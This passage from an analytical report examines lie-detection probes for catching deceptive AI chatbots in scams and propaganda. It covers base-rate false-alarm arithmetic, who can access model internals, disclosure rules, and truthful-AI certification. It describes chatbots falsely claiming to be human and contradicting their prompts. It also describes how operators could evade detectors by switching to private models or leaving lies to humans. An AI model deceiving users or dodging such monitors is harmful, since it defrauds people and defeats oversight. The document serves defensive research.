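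The two studies can be reconciled. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model argue both sides of a debate about whether it was conscious, the probe's results switched back and forth with the side the model was arguing. A clearly labelled science fiction story had much less effect. The researchers conclude that the model was adapting to a role rather than changing what it fundamentally knows or believes. So the model keeps its knowledge, as Pacchiardi and colleagues assumed, but a probe may pick up the character's view of the subject instead. The operator can cause this without erasing any of the model's knowledge. Training probes on data designed to remove misleading cues made them more accurate on short in-character answers, but nobody has shown that such a probe would stay accurate through weeks of conversation.

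The easiest way to reach what the model knows is to take it out of its role by resetting the conversation or removing the operator's instructions, but few people can do either.

### Who could run the detector?

| Who | Ask the model questions | Reset the conversation | Read activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of an email or article | No | No | No |
| Recipient chatting with the model | Yes, but the operator can see them | No | No |
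| Platform that only carries the messages | Only by posing as a recipient | No | No |
| Platform that hosts the chatbot | Yes | Yes | Only if it also runs the model |
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investigator with a seized computer | Yes, if the model is on it | Yes, if the model is on it | Yes, if the model is on it |

Pacchiardi and colleagues designed their detector for people talking to a model that someone else controls, but the woman writing to the engineer has only a chat window and can't reset the conversation. If she asked him all 48 questions, on topics such as Venezuela, blob fish and the ethics of lying, a person might take over from the model. She also wouldn't know which model she was talking to, so she couldn't choose a threshold. If she were already suspicious enough to try the detector, calling her bank would be more useful.

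She could also paste the engineer's messages into her own chatbot and ask whether they look like a scam. This may be worth doing, but it is not lie detection in the sense of the 2023 proposal, because her chatbot's activations would reveal nothing about the model that wrote the messages.

Someone who receives the phishing email or reads the article has even less access to the model. The model finished writing the text before they saw it, and a reply to the email may go to a person or to nobody.

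The provider has all the access a detector needs, but only to models that run on its own machines. If an operator has a private copy of an open-weight model, no outsider can examine it until the police seize the computer, and by then the victims have usually lost their money. The provider can still run a detector when a malicious service is built on a model such as Grok or Gemini.

### How many alarms would be right?

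Suppose a provider screens a million conversations, of which 1,000 are deceptive. The probe from Apollo Research caught 73.2% of lies in a role-playing test after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold, which was meant to give a 1% false alarm rate. At these rates, the probe would flag 732 of the deceptive conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only about 7% of the 10,722 alarms would be correct.

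A second check could help considerably. It would examine only about 1% of the conversations, so the provider could use a slower method that needs more computing power, such as a large language model that reads the whole exchange. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends this arrangement for recognising conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. Its probes did about as well as medium-sized language models and needed far less computing power.

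In the table, the second check catches 90% of the deceptive conversations it sees. Its error rates are invented.

| Method | Deceptive conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 732 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms | 659 | 500 | 57% |
| Second check wrongly confirms half of false alarms | 659 | 4,995 | 12% |

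The last row is included because two detectors often make the same mistakes. If the probe flags a conversation because the model is playing a villain in a story, a second model may flag it for the same reason. To learn how often this happens, the provider would need people to read a sample of the flagged conversations.

The 73.2% is also a high estimate. On models that researchers had trained to lie, the same type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. If its false-positive rate were still 1%, it would have caught only 5% of the lies. In the example, 50 of the 10,040 alarms would then be for deceptive conversations, or about one in 200.

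Both calculations treat a conversation as a single case, but a probe usually scores one statement at a time. If each honest message has a 1% chance of triggering the probe, and the errors are independent, an honest conversation of 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that before relying on a probe that did well in tests, one must check what an alarm refers to and whether the threshold still holds in the new setting. It also notes that even an AUC of 0.998 does not prove that a monitor recognises malicious content.

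Even a perfect lie detector would flag many conversations that aren't scams, because people ask chatbots to play human characters in games, stories and language lessons, and to keep claiming to be human. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations are like this, and each of the 1,000 scams also contains a lie. The detector would flag all 21,000, and fewer than 5% would be scams. The rest would still contain lies under the 2023 definition, but the people reading those lies had asked for them.

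A lie detector's alarms are much more likely to be right when there is already a reason for suspicion. If users have reported 10,000 conversations and 1,000 are deceptive, the probe with 73.2% detection and 1% false alarms would flag 732 deceptive conversations and 90 honest ones, so about 89% of its alarms would be right. A lie detector is therefore better suited to sorting conversations that are already under suspicion than to searching for suspicious ones.

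### What would operators do?

If a lie detector keeps flagging an operator's account, the operator can move to a provider that doesn't use one, or to a private model. Many operators already use several models and replace accounts as they lose them. Operators can also leave the false statements to a person and use the model for the rest, which is how most scam compounds already seem to work. Propagandists can rely on facts, as some already do.

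These changes put operators at a disadvantage, because models that people can run privately tend to be slower and less capable. A detector that pushed people off the best models could be useful even if it caught few operators. But providers would no longer see what the operators who left were doing, including the plans and progress reports that some of them share with ChatGPT.

We mostly don't know how well detectors would work against operators who stay and try to defeat them. Cooney and colleagues did not train any model to evade their detectors, though they describe doing so as an important next step. Their results therefore probably overstate how well the detectors would work against such operators. A provider would also have to retest its probe after every model update, since a change in the activations can make an old threshold wrong.

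### Where lie detection could still help

A provider already knows that its model is a machine, so it can catch false claims to be human just by detecting the claim, without a probe or a list of strange questions. *RealityTest* (2026) uses a language model to classify replies as admitting to being an AI, claiming to be human or avoiding the question, for example by remarking that identity is complex and philosophical. A provider could run a similar check on its own traffic.

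A lie detector would still have to distinguish deception from role-play. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes rules based on what the user asks. A model may answer "What was your childhood like?" in character, but must drop the role when the user sincerely asks whether it is a machine. Under these rules, a chatbot playing an engineer could describe his schooldays but could not deny being a chatbot.

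Training models to follow such rules may do more good than catching violations afterwards. In the experiments with professional personas, the instruction "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. A fraudster would not add that instruction, so a provider would have to build the behaviour into the model. This would protect only people who ask, and only from chatbots that run on the provider's models.

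A lie detector could add more when an automated scam depends on a hidden prompt. If the prompt describes a trading site as fake and the model assures a customer that the site is safe, the model has contradicted information it was given. A probe could flag such conversations with little compute, and a second model could then compare the prompt with the replies, since the provider has both. Ordinary filters do not look for this kind of contradiction. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool on romance-baiting dialogues, and the filters detected none of them. That result leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it is not evidence that a probe would do better.

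Websites that host other people's chatbots, such as Poe and FlowGPT, could test bots before many people use them. They could ask a bot whether it is human, then reset the conversation and ask again in a different way. They could also ask the bot factual questions and put the same questions to the underlying model without the bot's instructions. If the plain model correctly says that astronauts landed on the Moon and the bot says they did not, the bot's answer meets the 2023 definition of a lie. This test doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's activations, but a person would still have to decide whether the bot is propaganda or a joke.

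Investigators could make the same comparison with a model on a seized computer. If the operator had fine-tuned an open-weight model, investigators could ask it and the public original thousands of questions and see on which subjects the answers differ. This might reveal what a propagandist wanted the model to misrepresent, even if no written instructions survived. But the prompts, chat logs and payment records on the same computer would usually be better evidence. A probe might help investigators decide which of thousands of logged conversations to read first. It could not support a confident statement in court about what the model believed, a kind of claim that Cooney and colleagues consider far out of reach.

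### Standards for truthful AI

Two years before the lie detector was proposed, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should not make "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard avoids the question of what a model believes. One body could test and certify systems before release, and another could judge complaints about what they said afterwards.

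The standard concerns truthfulness rather than honesty. An honest system says only what it believes, but outsiders can't easily check its beliefs, and a developer could get round an honesty rule by building a system that believes falsehoods. A truthfulness standard would hold the developer responsible for false statements whether or not the system believed them. It would also cover repeating a common myth, which the 2023 definition of a lie leaves out.

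The standard clearly prohibits the engineer's claim to be human. It might also prohibit the demand for payment, if a system is expected to have some evidence before asserting that an invoice exists. But that rule would make it difficult for honest businesses to have a model draft their letters, unless the statement counts as the sender's own. In its narrow form, the standard would allow the slanted article, because it covers false statements and not misleading selections of true ones.

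Evans and colleagues' partial answer to this is what they call truthfulness amplification. If a system reliably gives true answers, a reader can ask it whether its previous answer was misleading or left out something important. A reader of the article about electricity prices could ask what else raises electricity bills. This works in a conversation with a certified system, but readers can't question the article, and its publisher would be unlikely to invite them to.

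Fraudsters would not apply for certification, so the standard could affect them only if people or platforms came to distrust uncertified systems. Evans and colleagues consider "walled gardens", online spaces that exclude systems that don't meet the standard. Enforcement would be easier if a few companies ran most systems than if anyone could run one. A chatbot that passes for a human would avoid the rules, so a walled garden would also need a way to verify which members are people.

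The blog post *truthfulness standards and credibility* objects that a certifying body would measure whether statements seem credible to its own assessors, because it can't measure truth directly, and that developers would train their systems to satisfy those assessors. Statements the assessors find credible would usually be true, but when one is false, the certificate could make it more persuasive. Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could take control of the evaluation and use it for censorship or propaganda.

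In an online discussion of *Truthful AI*, one participant suggested making the standards voluntary and letting people choose among competing evaluators. Another replied that this might divide the internet into several censorship and propaganda regimes, though that would be better than only one. Competition would prevent a single government from deciding what every certified system may say, but a propagandist could look for a sympathetic evaluator or invent one, much as Russian operators invented the International Burke Institute.
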